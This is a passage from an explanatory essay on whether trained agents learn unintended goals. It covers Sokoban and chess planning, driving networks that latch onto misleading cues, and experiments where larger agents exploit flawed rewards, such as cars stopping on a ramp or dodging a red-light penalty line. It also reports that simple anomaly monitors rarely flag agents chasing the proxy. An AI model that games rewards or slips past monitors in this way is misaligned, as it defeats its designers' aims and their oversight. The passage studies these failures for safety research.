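When Taufeeque and colleagues stopped forcing a worse plan on the agent, it usually formed a better one and followed it. An agent following a memorised route would not recover like this. The agent steers toward an outcome and adapts when something interferes, which fits the definition of a taste except that its designers intended the outcome.

Early in a level, the agent also sometimes walks in a circle without touching a box, although it loses 0.1 points for every step. The probes showed that its plan improved faster during these circles than at comparable moments. Making the agent wait six steps at the start removed about 75% of the early circles. When the researchers retrained it with a waiting action that had a smaller penalty than moving, it replaced many of the circling steps with waiting. The circling mostly gave the agent more time to plan, though someone who only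 watched it might suspect a taste for walking in circles.

Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues worked out part of the mechanism in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (2025). The network stores future moves in particular channels and extends paths forward from boxes and backward from targets. Obstacles produce negative values that spread back along a path and erase its last few steps, so another path can form. The weights that extend the paths encode how each move changes a position, so they form part of a learned model of the game.

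It is less clear whether the Sokoban network compares plans and chooses the best. In the earlier study, Taufeeque and colleagues could not find a representation of each plan's value and concluded, with low confidence, that the network does not choose this way. The network clearly predicts, but nobody has found in it a separate rating of outcomes that could be biased, like the one in the planner that Ngo and colleagues imagine.

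### Look-ahead in a chess network

Sokoban agents are small, and researchers train them partly to study them. *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Jenner, Kapur and colleagues, 2024) examines a network built to win games. The network is part of Leela Chess Zero, a chess program that normally combines it with a hand-written search through future moves. The researchers studied the network without the search. It still plays at a rating above 2600 on the website Lichess.

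The researchers started with 900,000 chess puzzles and kept 22,500 that Leela solved and a weaker network did not, since these were the most likely to require looking ahead. For each puzzle, they made a small change to the board that altered Leela's preferred move but hardly affected the weaker network. They then ran Leela on the original position, replacing its activations for one square at a time with those from the altered position.

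Leela's network keeps separate activations for every square of the board. If it looks ahead, activations on squares that matter only later in the game should affect its choice now. One such square is where the player would move a piece after the opponent's reply. Replacing that square's activations in one of the middle layers lowered the log odds of the correct first move by 1.88 on average, enough to cut a probability of 50% to 13%. Doing the same to the most influential square in each position that had no special role in the puzzle lowered the log odds by only 0.55 on average, which would cut 50% to about 37%.

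The researchers also found a component that often carries information from that later square back to the square of the first move. In over a tenth of the puzzles, setting a single number in it to zero cut the correct move's log odds by more than 1.5. A probe could read the later move from the network with 92% accuracy, compared with 15% from a randomly initialised copy.

This version of Leela learned by copying the results of searches that an earlier model had run, not by playing for reward. Copying can therefore produce look-ahead, which matters for driving because imitation is the dominant method there. But a network probably learns look-ahead more directly from the results of a chess search than from a record of someone's steering.

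Jenner and colleagues chose puzzles that favour look-ahead, and they followed only one line of play in each. *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) found that Leela can process positions up to seven moves ahead and considers several lines, but that this varies greatly with the position. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025) repeats the tests on puzzles that Leela gets wrong, and attributes the failures to learned priors, roughly habits of judgement, that override the look-ahead. A network that can plan may still act on habit, so researchers have to test whether planning produced the behaviour that worries them.

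### Inside driving networks

In *What Probing Reveals about Autonomous Driving*, Jeon, Kim and colleagues (2026) studied a driving policy trained by copying humans, another trained by reinforcement learning, and a model that predicts the paths of several vehicles at once. They used probes to read the network's predictions of where other vehicles would be one to four seconds later, and the vehicle's own planned path.

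They then edited the network's prediction for another vehicle, for example to show the vehicle crossing the car's path. The car's own plan, as read by the second probe, changed in 36 of 59 cases for the copying policy, 37 of 58 for reinforcement learning and 40 of 64 for the path predictor. This suggests that the networks use their predictions of other vehicles to plan. But the experiment measured a plan decoded from activations, so it does not show how often the car would have driven differently.

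These predictions often came too late. The copying policy's representation of the dangerous vehicle became clearly concentrated near the car only in the last second before a simulated collision. The reinforcement-learning policy showed a similar pattern, but it rarely crashed, so there was less evidence. Both policies also drove worse when the researchers removed all the other vehicles, which should have made the task easier. They seem to have learned to rely partly on the presence of traffic, though training on more data reduced the problem.

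A probe can find only what researchers think to look for, whereas a *sparse autoencoder* can find features they didn't specify in advance. It is a second network that learns to rewrite each set of activations as a combination of a few features from a large dictionary. Researchers then work out what the features mean. In *Mechanistic Interpretability for End-to-End Self-Driving*, Gagvani, Namikas and colleagues (2026) trained one on a planner that receives a front-camera image, the car's recent motion and a route instruction to go left, right or straight.

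The features formed four groups, corresponding to left turns, right turns, driving straight at low speed and driving straight at high speed. The groups identified the route instruction with 98.3% accuracy. This accuracy is less informative than the effects of changing individual features, because the planner received the route instruction and the car's recent motion as inputs. Strengthening or weakening individual features changed the planned position, curvature and braking in predictable ways. Some features also responded when the researchers edited a traffic light or stop sign in the image.

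Motzkus and Bernhard (2026), in *Driving the Wrong Way*, used sparse autoencoders to find features associated with driving errors. Suppressing these features made the car better at avoiding collisions, obeying traffic lights and staying on the drivable area, without any retraining. This could be a practical way to remove a harmful tendency once someone has found it. But a feature that causes errors may be a misleading cue rather than a taste for some outcome, and suppressing it would then correct a mistake of perception.

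### What evidence of a wider taste would look like

Networks trained on one task can therefore represent goals, contain competing motives and look ahead. None of these studies found a network that planned toward an unintended outcome beyond its task. The maze mouse has an unintended motive but hasn't been shown to plan, and the Sokoban agent plans toward the goal its designers set. The driving networks planned only a few seconds ahead in Jeon and colleagues' tests.

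To test whether a car had the taste for quiet roads described earlier, researchers would first look for a representation of quietness that a probe could read more easily from the network's activations than from the raw input. They would then raise the quietness that the network assigns to a busy road, which should make the car choose that road if it has the taste. If the same edit also changed where the car parked and which lane it used, that would be evidence that quietness was a general aim rather than part of one reflex.

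They would also have to rule out a false belief, which may have been the tree-chopping agent's only fault. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) offers one approach, although it studies language models. It probes an agent's internal representation of its surroundings, so researchers can judge its actions against what it represents as true. If the car diverted traffic while correctly representing the harm to other drivers, ignorance would not explain its behaviour.

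The strongest evidence would come from giving the car a new ability, such as choosing its departure time. If it waited until 3 a.m. without being trained to, and stopped waiting when researchers suppressed its representation of quietness, that would show a taste for quiet affecting its behaviour outside the original task. Researchers could not run this test on most driving networks, because they have no output for choosing a departure time.

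The closest existing experiment is again in Sokoban. Taufeeque and colleagues replaced the network's final stage so that it could play on larger boards than it had trained on. The modified network solved 64 of 484 levels that were larger in both dimensions, some with three to four times the training area and number of boxes. Its planning and intended goal both carried over to the larger boards, but it still had only the same four moves.

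Failing to find a taste would be weak evidence that a network lacks one. Mini and colleagues missed some of the mouse's cheese-seeking mechanisms even though they knew what they were looking for. Sparse autoencoders reduce the need to guess in advance what a network represents, but researchers usually interpret a feature by looking at the scenes that activate it most. In ordinary traffic, a feature for quiet roads and a feature for good trips could respond to the same scenes, so this method might not distinguish them.

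## Driving systems that learned the wrong cue

For years, engineers have found unintended habits in driving networks, usually when a network that did well on recorded data drove badly. Most documented cases come from imitation learning and involve a misleading cue, an input that accompanied the right action in the recordings but was not the reason for it.

### The brake light on the dashboard

In *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (2019), de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine imagine training two identical networks to copy a human driver. One receives a picture of the windscreen and the dashboard, where a light comes on whenever the driver brakes. The other receives the same picture with the dashboard masked. Both match the recorded driving closely, but only the second drives well on the road. The first has learned to brake when the light is on. On the road, the light comes on only after the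 network itself brakes, so it stays off and the car does not brake for a pedestrian.

The mistake arises because the network learns to copy the driver one frame at a time, predicting from each observation what the driver did at that moment. Suppose a driver brakes for three seconds and the camera takes ten frames a second. The brake light is off in the first braking frame and on in the other 29. A network that predicts braking whenever the light is on is wrong only when braking starts and when it stops, and a light is much easier to detect than a half-hidden pedestrian.

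The previous situation and action, Z = [Xₜ₋₁, Aₜ₋₁], affect both what the camera records now and what the driver does now. Something in the picture, such as a brake indicator light, can therefore predict the driver's action without causing it. More recordings of the same kind do not reveal that a system has mistaken the light for a cause of braking, because the two occur together in all of them, including those that researchers hold back for testing. Switching the light on by hand would show that it does not make the driver brake, but ordinary recordings contain no such experiments.

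De Haan and colleagues tested the idea in five simulated tasks: getting a car up a hill, making a one-legged robot hop, and three Atari games. In each task, some networks were also given the expert's previous action, either as an extra number or as a small symbol in the picture. All the networks predicted the expert's actions almost perfectly on data they had not trained on. As the number of demonstrations grew, the networks without the previous action approached the expert's score, while those given it needed many more demonstrations or never caught up. In Pong, the networks given the previous action predicted the expert's actions better than the others but played worse.

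De Haan and colleagues also point to an earlier driving experiment by Wang and colleagues in the video game Grand Theft Auto V. A network that received the car's past positions predicted held-out driving better than one that did not (a perplexity of 0.834 against 0.989, where lower is better). But when it drove, it covered only 54% of the distance the other network did, needed more than twice as many interventions and had nearly twice as many collisions, although the collision counts varied widely. One would expect this if the network had learned to continue whatever it was already doing. The experiment did not identify which part of the history caused the worse driving.

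### Finding the real causes by experiment

The remedy in *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* starts by training one network that can act on any subset of its inputs. Let X be a list of n input variables and G a list of n zeros and ones that marks which variables the network may use. The policy is

π_G(X) = f([X ⊙ G, G]),

where ⊙ multiplies the two lists entry by entry, so that a zero in G erases the corresponding variable. Training picks G at random each time, and the network learns to imitate the expert with every subset.

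The researchers then run the policy with different subsets and record the total reward of each run. They fit a weight to each variable and choose subsets with probability

p(G) ∝ exp(w · G),

so variables that help the policy earn reward appear more and more often. Thirty variables have more than a billion possible subsets, but this method has to estimate only about thirty weights. Where an expert is available, the researchers can instead ask what to do in the situations where the subsets disagree most.

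In the hill and hopping tasks, a few tens of trial runs closed most of the gap, and the method kept the real causes and discarded the previous action. A rival method needed about 1,500 runs to do as well on the hopping task. In Pong and one other Atari game, the corrected policy performed as well as a network trained without the misleading symbol. Asking an expert helped in the two simpler tasks but not in the Atari games.

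The method needs inputs that are already separated into meaningful variables. When the researchers mixed the hill task's three numbers, the reward after expert queries fell from −140 to −165. They did not test the method on realistic driving, where the trial runs would have to take place in a simulator because the policy might ignore pedestrians. The method also removes a cue only if relying on that cue lowers the reward in the trial runs, so it would not remove a taste for quiet roads that did not lower it.

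Six years later, causal confusion was still a live problem. Banayeeanzade, Bahrani and colleagues (2025), in *GABRIL*, tackled it by recording where people looked while they drove. They added a term to the training loss,

L = L_copy + λ L_gaze,

where L_copy measures errors in predicting the driver's action and L_gaze measures the mismatch between the person's gaze and the parts of the image where the network is most active. The network needs no gaze data after training. Using 71 minutes of driving in CARLA, an open-source driving simulator, they report an improvement over plain copying that was 76% larger than the next-best method's. That figure compares improvements, so it does not say how often the car still goes wrong.

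Data on where drivers look should help a system learn to ignore a dashboard light, since drivers seldom look at one before braking. It helps less when the misleading cue is a number, such as the car's speed, that does not come through the camera.

### The car that stays stopped

Speed is the misleading cue in *Exploring the Limitations of Behavior Cloning for Autonomous Driving* (Codevilla, López and colleagues, 2019). The paper's network copied a scripted expert driver in the CARLA simulator. It received one camera image, the car's speed and a command such as "take the next left". It needed the speed because a single image does not show how fast the car is moving.

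A car that stops at a red light stays still in nearly every frame until the light changes. If the wait lasts 30 seconds at ten frames a second, the rule "no throttle at zero speed" is right in about 299 of 300 frames. A network that learns this rule stops correctly but has trouble setting off again. Codevilla and colleagues call this the inertia problem.

"Exploring the Limitations of Behavior Cloning for Autonomous Driving" measured inertia, the tendency of a stopped car to stay stopped, with the NoCrash benchmark, in which the car has to reach a destination in time without a serious collision. The paper attributed a failure to inertia when the car had sat for at least eight seconds without using the throttle. When networks were trained on 2, 10, 50 and 100 hours of driving, the share of failures due to inertia rose with the amount of data, and in most conditions the network trained on 10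 hours had the best overall success rate. The extra hours contained much more ordinary driving but not enough variety.

This is direct evidence that more training can strengthen a system's reliance on a wrong cue. However, the extra data came from the same source as the rest. An agent that had to finish journeys to earn reward would lose reward every time it sat at a green light.

To address this, Codevilla and colleagues trained the network to predict the car's speed from the image as well as to drive. This pushed its visual layers to represent things that explain speed, such as free space ahead or the colour of a traffic light. The success rate in a new town with new weather changed as follows.

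| Traffic | Without speed prediction | With speed prediction |
|---|---:|---:|
| None | 66% | 90% |
| Moderate | 54% | 56% |
| Dense | 13% | 24% |

The researchers still saw cars that would not restart, and they describe the remedy as "not a final solution". The habit also depended partly on chance. Two networks differed only in their random seed, but one hit other vehicles more often and the other tended to stop even when there was no danger. Anyone who tested only the second might have concluded that this training method produces overly cautious cars.

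### Steering for the next route marker

A car in CARLA can receive its route as a list of markers in the centre of the lane, about 30 metres apart on average. In *Hidden Biases of End-to-End Driving Models*, Jaeger, Chitta and Geiger (2023) asked why networks that copied an expert and received these markers stayed on their routes so well, even though small steering errors should have built up until the car was lost.

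The researchers trained one version of a driving network called TransFuser with the markers and another with only commands such as "turn right". The version with markers completed 84% of its routes on average and never strayed far from them. The other completed 56% and strayed 0.86 times per kilometre. When the researchers then forced cars out of their lanes, the networks with markers planned a path straight toward the nearest marker, which usually brought the cars back to the middle of the lane.

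The expert's recorded path always passed through the markers, so driving toward them worked in training. It also works on the road while the next marker is close, but when the marker lies beyond a bend, the car cuts the corner and enters the opposing lane.

TransFuser also draws an overhead map of the road as a side task. In one case where it cut a corner, the map was quite accurate, but the planned path did not follow the map. Jaeger and colleagues suspect this happens because TransFuser averages its visual features over the whole scene before planning. The averaging discards much of the information about where things are, while the marker's position reaches the planner intact. This would explain the error without assuming that the network prefers the marker.

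Their results support this explanation. When they replaced the averaging step with a component that preserves positions, route completion rose to 93% and collisions with fixed objects fell from 1.04 to 0.55 per kilometre. Training on images from a shifted and rotated camera, which taught the network to recover from errors, reduced these collisions to 0.10 per kilometre. The researchers therefore corrected much of the habit without changing the data's basic content or the car's instructions.

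The researchers also found an unintended habit that made the car safer. The expert drove at only four target speeds: 29, 18, 7 and 0 km/h. When it was unclear whether a light would change or a cyclist would cut in, TransFuser planned a speed between two of these, which slowed the car. An observer could easily have mistaken this averaging for a taste for caution. When the researchers changed the output so that the network had to choose the most likely speed, collisions with vehicles rose from 0.70 to 1.25 per kilometre. Averaging the speeds, weighted by their probabilities, lowered the figure to 0.83.

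### Good scores without looking at the road

Some misleading cues go unnoticed because relying on them also improves test scores. Many researchers test planners on nuScenes, a public collection of recorded drives, by comparing the planned path with the one the human driver took. The planner never controls a car. Li, Yu and colleagues (2023) found in *Is Ego Status All You Need for Open-Loop End-to-End Autonomous Driving?* that 73.9% of the data is straight-ahead driving, where continuing at the same speed is usually right.

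Researchers built a small network that received the car's speed, acceleration, heading and route command but no camera images. The positions it planned were on average 0.35 metres from the human driver's. Two well-known camera-based systems, UniAD and VAD, averaged 0.46 and 0.37 metres when they also received the car's motion.

Li and colleagues then tampered with VAD's inputs. Replacing every camera image with a blank one made VAD unable to detect anything, yet its average error rose only from 0.37 to 0.46 metres. Halving the speed reading while leaving the images alone raised the error to 3.19 metres. VAD could use its cameras, but it planned mostly from data about the car's own motion.

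To expose the weakness, the researchers counted how often a planned path crossed the edge of the road. The network without cameras did so in 2.93% of cases, compared with 2.47% for VAD and 1.59% for UniAD. The new measure could also be misleading. When the researchers set VAD's speed reading to zero, it planned to stay almost still, and its rate fell to 1.23%.

NAVSIM, a benchmark that current planners use, closes some of these gaps. It selects scenes where past motion does not reveal the right plan, according to *FlowR2A* (2026). *S2Planner* (2026) gives the score for the benchmark's first version as

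PDMS = NC × DAC × (5EP + 5TTC + 2C) / 12.

NC is the term for avoiding at-fault collisions, DAC for staying in the drivable area, EP for making progress, TTC for keeping a safe time to collision, and C for comfort. NC and DAC multiply the rest of the score, so a plan that leaves the road can no longer score well by resembling human driving in other respects.

The conditions for the older problems still exist. NAVSIM still supplies the car's own motion, so a planner can rely on it, though speed alone should no longer be enough for a high score. It supplies a driving command instead of route markers, so planners can't learn the marker shortcut on this benchmark, but systems that still use markers can. NAVSIM also tests only a single four-second plan while the other vehicles replay their recorded movements, so it cannot show whether a car that fails to set off at a green light would ever start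 moving.

### What driving rewards ask for

Reinforcement learning avoids some of these problems because it penalises a car that never restarts, as long as finishing the journey earns reward. But designers then have to write the reward. Knox and colleagues, who also found rules of thumb in published rewards, used those rewards to compare a car that stays parked with one that drives well until it crashes halfway to its destination. Of nine reward functions that allowed the comparison, seven scored the crash higher.

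They also calculated how much risk each reward would accept. For some probability of success p, setting off is exactly as good as staying parked:

G(parked) = p × G(success) + (1 − p) × G(crash).

Under a given reward, a car with a success rate below p should not drive at all. Knox and colleagues converted p into kilometres per collision and compared it with rough estimates for human drivers. Even under the strictest of the nine rewards, a car could crash 2,000 times as often as a legally drunk American aged 16 or 17 and still score better by driving than by not driving. One of the nine came from work on a racing game, where real-world standards do not fit.

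Knox and colleagues say that training can start with a small penalty for crashing and raise it to the proper level as the car improves. This addresses a possible objection from designers that a heavy penalty would teach a beginner never to move. They saw no blatantly catastrophic loopholes in the driving research, perhaps because designers had already noticed and removed them. All eight groups that described their method had adjusted the reward by trial and error, which may hide problems that appear only when the car trains for longer or drives somewhere new.

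Hand-written objectives can also cause problems in a system that learned by imitation. UniAD, one such system, has an optional step that adjusts the planned path to avoid other vehicles. Li and colleagues found that this step reduced the collision rate from 0.62% to 0.51% but raised the rate of crossing the kerb from 1.72% to 7.83%. Kerb crossings rose because nothing in the step kept the path on the road, and the usual test did not count them.

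### Self-play and the red light

Despite these problems, a fairly simple reward can produce good driving at a large enough scale. In *Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play*, Cusumano-Towner, Hafner and colleagues (2025) used self-play to train a policy on 1.6 billion kilometres of simulated driving. Their simulator, Gigaflow, produced 42 years of driving per hour on one computer with eight graphics processors. The policy had never trained on human driving, but it achieved the best results on three benchmarks, including one with recorded human traffic.

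This counts against the claim that reward-trained cars must drive badly because their rewards are crude. But the benchmarks gave the policy only ordinary control of a car, so they could not show what it would do with wider powers. *TerraZero* (2026) notes that the policy was trained entirely on synthetic maps, and *SPACeR* (2025) warns that policies trained this way may fail to coordinate safely with people.

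In *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving*, Sisask, Tampuu and Matiisen (2026) of the University of Tartu tried to reproduce the approach on a map of their city. They rewarded cars for reaching points along the route, aligning with the road, staying near the lane centre and continuing to move. They penalised collisions, hitting the road edge, crossing the stop line at a red light and harsh acceleration. Following Gigaflow, they varied the weights of most of these rewards and penalties between cars.

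The Tartu reward would do poorly on Knox and colleagues' risk test. Each point on the route is worth 0.25, and a drive has up to eight. At the strictest setting, a crash subtracts 1 + 0.1v, where v is the speed in metres per second, so a crash at 10 metres per second subtracts 2. Counting only these two terms, a full drive earns 2 and a drive that crashes halfway earns −1, so one successful drive would offset two crashes. (The true penalty is larger, because a crash at this setting also ends the run and the car loses all later rewards.) A similar reward still produced careful driving in Gigaflow, presumably because a skilled driver can avoid crashes without giving up much progress. The test shows how lenient a reward is towards a bad driver, which may not predict how a car trained on that reward will drive.

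However, the policy found a gap in the reward. The training simulator represented a red light as a coloured line across the lane entering the junction, and penalised cars for touching it. The policy sometimes drove around the line in the oncoming lane and ran the red light without a penalty. The researchers examined 110 red-light violations in CARLA and found that about 16% were of this kind. In the other 84%, the car had already crossed the line when the light changed, which CARLA counts as a violation but the training simulator did not.

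Gigaflow's policy hardly ever ran a red light in the same benchmarks, although its training treated traffic lights in a very similar way, as far as Sisask and colleagues know. Its network was also about ten times as large. This result is a reason to doubt that better drivers always exploit such gaps more, but the maps and training also differed, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of capability. Sisask and colleagues propose a further penalty for driving through a junction while the light is red.

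Their policy also ignored signs that carried no reward. In 63 situations where two cars approached a junction and one faced a stop line, the cars never collided, but the car on the main road, which had priority, gave way 59% of the time. Hiding the stop lines changed the outcome in only one case, so the cars had apparently learned to avoid each other without learning which should go first.

That works among copies of the same policy, but not always with other drivers. In CARLA, the policy sometimes overtook into oncoming traffic, met another car and stopped, and then neither moved. The researchers list relying too much on other vehicles to cooperate among its main faults. *Beyond Self-Play and Scale* (2026) found a broader version of the problem. It trained planners for 100 billion steps with either a simple or a more detailed reward, then tested them among copies of themselves and among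 cars following a fixed driving formula. More training alone did not make good driving in one kind of traffic carry over to the other. According to the paper, Gigaflow solved much of this problem by varying the reward weights, which filled the roads with different kinds of drivers.

### Does the car seek out its cue?

A misleading cue affects when a car does something, whereas a taste is a tendency to bring something about. If the brake-light car had a taste for the light, it would brake to switch the light on. The car in the thought experiment instead keeps driving until the light comes on. The table classifies the cases above by this distinction and by the three ways a trained car can go wrong.

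| Case | Kind of failure | Does the car seek out the cue? |
|---|---|---|
| Braking only when the light is on | Capability failure | No |
| Staying stopped after a red light | Capability failure | Probably not |
| Steering straight for a route marker | Borderline goal misgeneralisation | Yes, in a limited way |
| Planning from the car's own speed | Capability failure, hidden by the test | No |
| Passing beside the red-light line | Reward misspecification | It avoids a penalty that designers wrote |
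| Expecting other cars to give way | Mostly capability failure | No sign of it |

The rewards that Knox and colleagues criticised are also cases of misspecification, whether or not any car learned to act on their flaws.

The stopped car may have a taste for stillness, or it may merely associate zero speed with no throttle. These explanations are hard to tell apart while the car stands still, because its speed stays at zero. Researchers could test them by setting the simulated car rolling at a red-light junction after the light has turned green. A car with a taste for stillness would brake to a halt, whereas one that had only learned the association would drive on. Li and colleagues came close to this test with VAD. When they gave it a false speed, it planned to continue at about that speed, whereas a planner with a favourite speed would have planned to return to its favourite.

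The car's pull toward the route marker comes closest to a taste. When researchers pushed the car out of its lane, it changed its path to reach the marker, so it steered toward an outcome and adapted to interference. Under Shah and colleagues' loose definition of a goal, this could count as competent pursuit of the wrong goal. However, the designers supplied the marker as an instruction, and a car that cuts a corner into oncoming traffic is not driving very competently. The car seems to respond to markers much as a thermostat responds to temperature, since nothing suggests that it plans how to reach them or would look for more.

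The way these networks learned helps to explain why tastes are hard to find among them. Codevilla and colleagues write the training objective for imitation as

θ* = argmin_θ Σᵢ ℓ(π(oᵢ, cᵢ; θ), aᵢ),

where oᵢ is the observation in frame i, cᵢ the route command, aᵢ the expert's action and ℓ the error in predicting it. The loss for each frame depends only on the action in that frame. The network gains nothing in training from bringing about an observation it will receive later. It could still copy a person's goal-seeking, and the chess network that learned to look ahead by copying search results shows that imitation can teach planning. But copying gives a network no separate reason to make a brake light come on.

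Reinforcement learning credits an action for what follows it, which makes self-play cars a better place to look for tastes. The Tartu experiment included a small test for one possible taste, a fixed preference for the middle of the lane. Sisask and colleagues moved the position that earned the most reward by up to 30 centimetres to either side, using a different shift for each car, and told the policy what the shift was. The cars' actual positions clustered closely around the rewarded ones, except near the largest shifts to the right, where the edge of the road probably got in the way. If the policy had acquired its own preference for the lane centre, the cars should have stayed closer to it than the rewarded positions were.

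## Experiments that raise capability while the proxy stays the same

Researchers can test whether capability makes a proxy harmful by training agents of differing capability on the same flawed reward. Pan and colleagues did this with nine rewards in four simulated tasks. Their results show what can happen as an agent gets better at pursuing a proxy, but not how often a network acquires one on its own, because the researchers wrote the flaws into the rewards.

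### Nine flawed rewards

In the traffic task, a trained network sets the acceleration of one or more cars, while a standard formula for human driving controls the rest. In the epidemic task, the network decides each day whether to tighten, relax or keep social-distancing rules, which have five levels. In the glucose task, it gives insulin every five minutes to a simulated patient with type 1 diabetes. The fourth task is Riverraid, an Atari game in which the player flies a plane along a river and shoots enemies.

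For each task, Pan and colleagues defined a true reward and trained networks of very different sizes on proxies for it. Some proxies gave the right considerations the wrong weights. Others used a poor measure of what the designers wanted, left something out, or measured only part of the road.

| Task | Flaw in the reward | Did true reward fall in larger networks? | Was the change sudden? |
|---|---|---|---|
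| Traffic | Penalises acceleration too little | No | No |
| Traffic | Penalises lane changes too little | Yes | Yes |
| Traffic | Rewards average speed instead of short journeys | Yes | Yes |
| Traffic | Measures speed only near the merge | Yes | Yes |
| Epidemic | Gives health too little weight | No | No |
| Epidemic | Ignores political cost | Yes | Yes |
| Riverraid | Gives smooth movement too little weight | No | No |
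| Riverraid | Adds a penalty for shooting | No | No |
| Glucose | Counts health risk instead of cost | Yes | No |

The true reward fell in five of the nine cases. In four of the five, the agent's behaviour changed abruptly above a certain network size, a change that Pan and colleagues call a phase transition. Someone who had tested only smaller networks would have had little warning of it.

Not all five cases are clearly harmful. In the epidemic task, the larger network tightened the rules earlier than the smaller one, and so kept both intensive-care use and the average level of restrictions low. This scores worse on the true reward because strict rules are unpopular when few people are visibly ill, but many people might prefer it. In the glucose task, the larger network used more insulin but reduced the risk of dangerously low blood sugar, which was better for a patient who wanted the safest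 treatment. Pan and colleagues priced an emergency visit at $1,350 and a unit of insulin at $0.32, and found that the larger network's treatment cost more overall, so it was worse for a patient who needed the cheapest option. At those prices, extra insulin saves money only if it takes fewer than about 4,200 units to prevent one visit.

In one version of Riverraid, the proxy rewarded the agent for surviving as long as possible while shooting as little as possible, and the true reward was the game's score. One might expect an agent that avoids shooting to score badly in a shooting game. Larger networks did shoot less, but they also flew better, survived much longer and earned points by passing checkpoints, so they did better on both the proxy and the true reward. (Some agents also found a bug that held the plane still at the start while the game ran on, which is an excellent way to survive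 without shooting.)

### Cars that stop on the ramp

In the best-known case, networks controlled cars joining a motorway from a ramp. The designers wanted short journeys but rewarded high average speed. Smaller networks merged their cars, which slowed the motorway traffic slightly. Networks above a certain size stopped their cars on the ramp and never merged them. This raised the average speed, because far more cars were on the motorway than on the ramp, but it made the average journey take much longer.

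Some invented numbers show how this can happen. Suppose 2 cars merge at 15 metres per second and slow 20 others to 20 metres per second. The average speed is

(2 × 15 + 20 × 20) / 22 = 19.5 metres per second,

and the average time to cover a kilometre is 51.5 seconds. If the 2 cars stop on the ramp instead, the other 20 can drive at 25 metres per second, and the average speed rises to 22.7. Those 20 cars now take only 40 seconds each. But if the stopped cars wait for 600 seconds, and we count that as their journey time, the average time rises to 90.9 seconds.

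The two measures diverge because a stopped car contributes zero to the average speed however long it waits, while its journey time keeps growing. In this example, stopping would improve the average journey time if each of the two cars completed its whole journey in less than about 167 seconds. The proxy is therefore harmful only when stops are long.

Stopping is one of the easiest things a car can do, so the larger networks, like the tree-chopping agent, probably only learned that using an ability they already had increased their reward, rather than gaining a new one.

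The merging case is also less typical than its fame might imply. Pan and colleagues measured the correlation between each proxy and the true reward over 30 runs. It was positive in most cases, including some where larger networks did harm, so an agent can go wrong even when its proxy usually agrees with the true reward. The correlation was negative when speed was rewarded at the merge, so that proxy was a poor guide from the start.

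The other measures of capability gave less clear results. When the network could control a car's acceleration in finer steps, the true reward fell but the proxy reward stayed about the same. Better information about infections in the epidemic task lowered the true reward slightly, again with no clear gain in the proxy. Neither result fits the idea that a more capable agent gives up true reward to get more of the proxy. Longer training in Riverraid fits it better. With a proxy that gave smooth movement too little weight, both rewards rose at first, and then the true reward fell. The same proxy appears to have done no harm in larger networks, so the effect of greater capability can depend on the kind of capability.

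Pan and colleagues also tested whether a monitor could detect the change without access to the true reward. Each monitor compared networks with a small one that behaved acceptably and flagged those whose actions differed too much. Monitors were scored by the chance that they would rank a bad network as more suspicious than an acceptable one, so guessing would score 50%. The three monitors scored 52.7%, 55.4% and 71.4% on the merging task with the speed proxy, and each fell below 60% on at least one task. These figures are rough, since each task had only 10 to 23 networks, but they suggest that unusual behaviour is not a reliable sign that a network is pursuing a proxy.

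A learned taste could have similar effects, because maximising average speed has the same consequences whether a designer wrote that target or the network learned it. But Pan and colleagues could keep each proxy the same across network sizes only because they had written it. Researchers cannot hold a learned taste fixed in this way, because each size needs its own training run, and a larger network might learn a different taste or the intended goal. Ramanauskas and Şimşek found that preferences varied even between networks of the same size that started from different random seeds.

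### How often more optimisation does harm

Nine hand-picked proxies are a poor guide to how often this happens. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Bai and colleagues, 2023) uses randomly generated proxies instead. Goodhart's law is the adage that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

They used small artificial worlds, such as grids of up to 14 by 14 squares and random networks of up to 512 states. In each world they drew two rewards at random, took one as the true reward R₀, and mixed in more and more of the other, R₁, to make a series of proxies:

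Rₜ = (1 − t)R₀ + tR₁.

They then varied how strictly the policy maximised the proxy, from acting at random to acting perfectly. One method adds a bonus for randomness, so that the policy maximises R(s, a) + αH(π(s)), where H measures how random its choice is. A smaller α means stronger optimisation. If J₀ is the policy's expected true reward and λ runs from 0 (random) to 1 (perfect), the harm from optimising too far is

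drop = max over λ of J₀(π_λ) − J₀(π₁).

In 19.3% of 30,400 cases, optimising the proxy all the way gave less true reward than stopping earlier. That proportion depends on how the researchers generated the worlds and rewards, so it does not estimate the risk for a car. The drop in true reward was less severe for agents that gave most weight to immediate rewards, which suggests that planning further ahead makes a flawed target more dangerous.

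Karwowski and colleagues use geometry to explain the drop in true reward. A policy's expected reward is η · R, where η lists how often the policy takes each action in each state, with later steps counting for less, and R lists the corresponding rewards. The possible values of η form a solid with flat faces. Training moves η in the direction that raises the proxy fastest. If that direction is less than 90 degrees from the one that raises the true reward fastest, the true reward also rises at first. When η reaches a face of the solid, it can only slide along that face, which may raise the proxy while lowering the true reward.

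In a simplified, invented example, a car divides its effort between quietness, x, and punctuality, y, with x + y at most 1. The true value of a trip is x + 2y, but the proxy is 2x + y. Starting from zero, the fastest way to raise the proxy is to increase x twice as fast as y. The car reaches its effort limit at x = 2/3 and y = 1/3, where the true value is 4/3. It can still raise the proxy by giving up punctuality for quietness, so it ends at x = 1 and y = 0, where the true value is only 1. With a better proxy of x + 1.1y, the car would instead give up quietness for punctuality and end at x = 0 and y = 1, where the true value is 2, the highest possible.

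The researchers also prove that designers can avoid the drop by stopping early. They need to know the largest angle θ that could separate the proxy from the true reward. They should stop as soon as

(gain in proxy) / (distance moved by η) < sin θ × |R₁|,

where R₁ now stands for the proxy and |R₁| for its size. In the example, θ is about 37 degrees and the threshold is 1.34. The gain falls to 0.71 when the effort runs out, so training stops with the true value at 4/3.

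This rule prevented the drop in every experiment, but it gave up 10% to 44% of the reward on average, depending on the world, because it has to be safe for every true reward within the angle θ, including ones for which carrying on would have helped. Designers may be able to estimate θ for a reward they wrote by checking it against expert judgement, but they have no obvious way to estimate it for a taste they don't know about.

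### Optimising a learned judge

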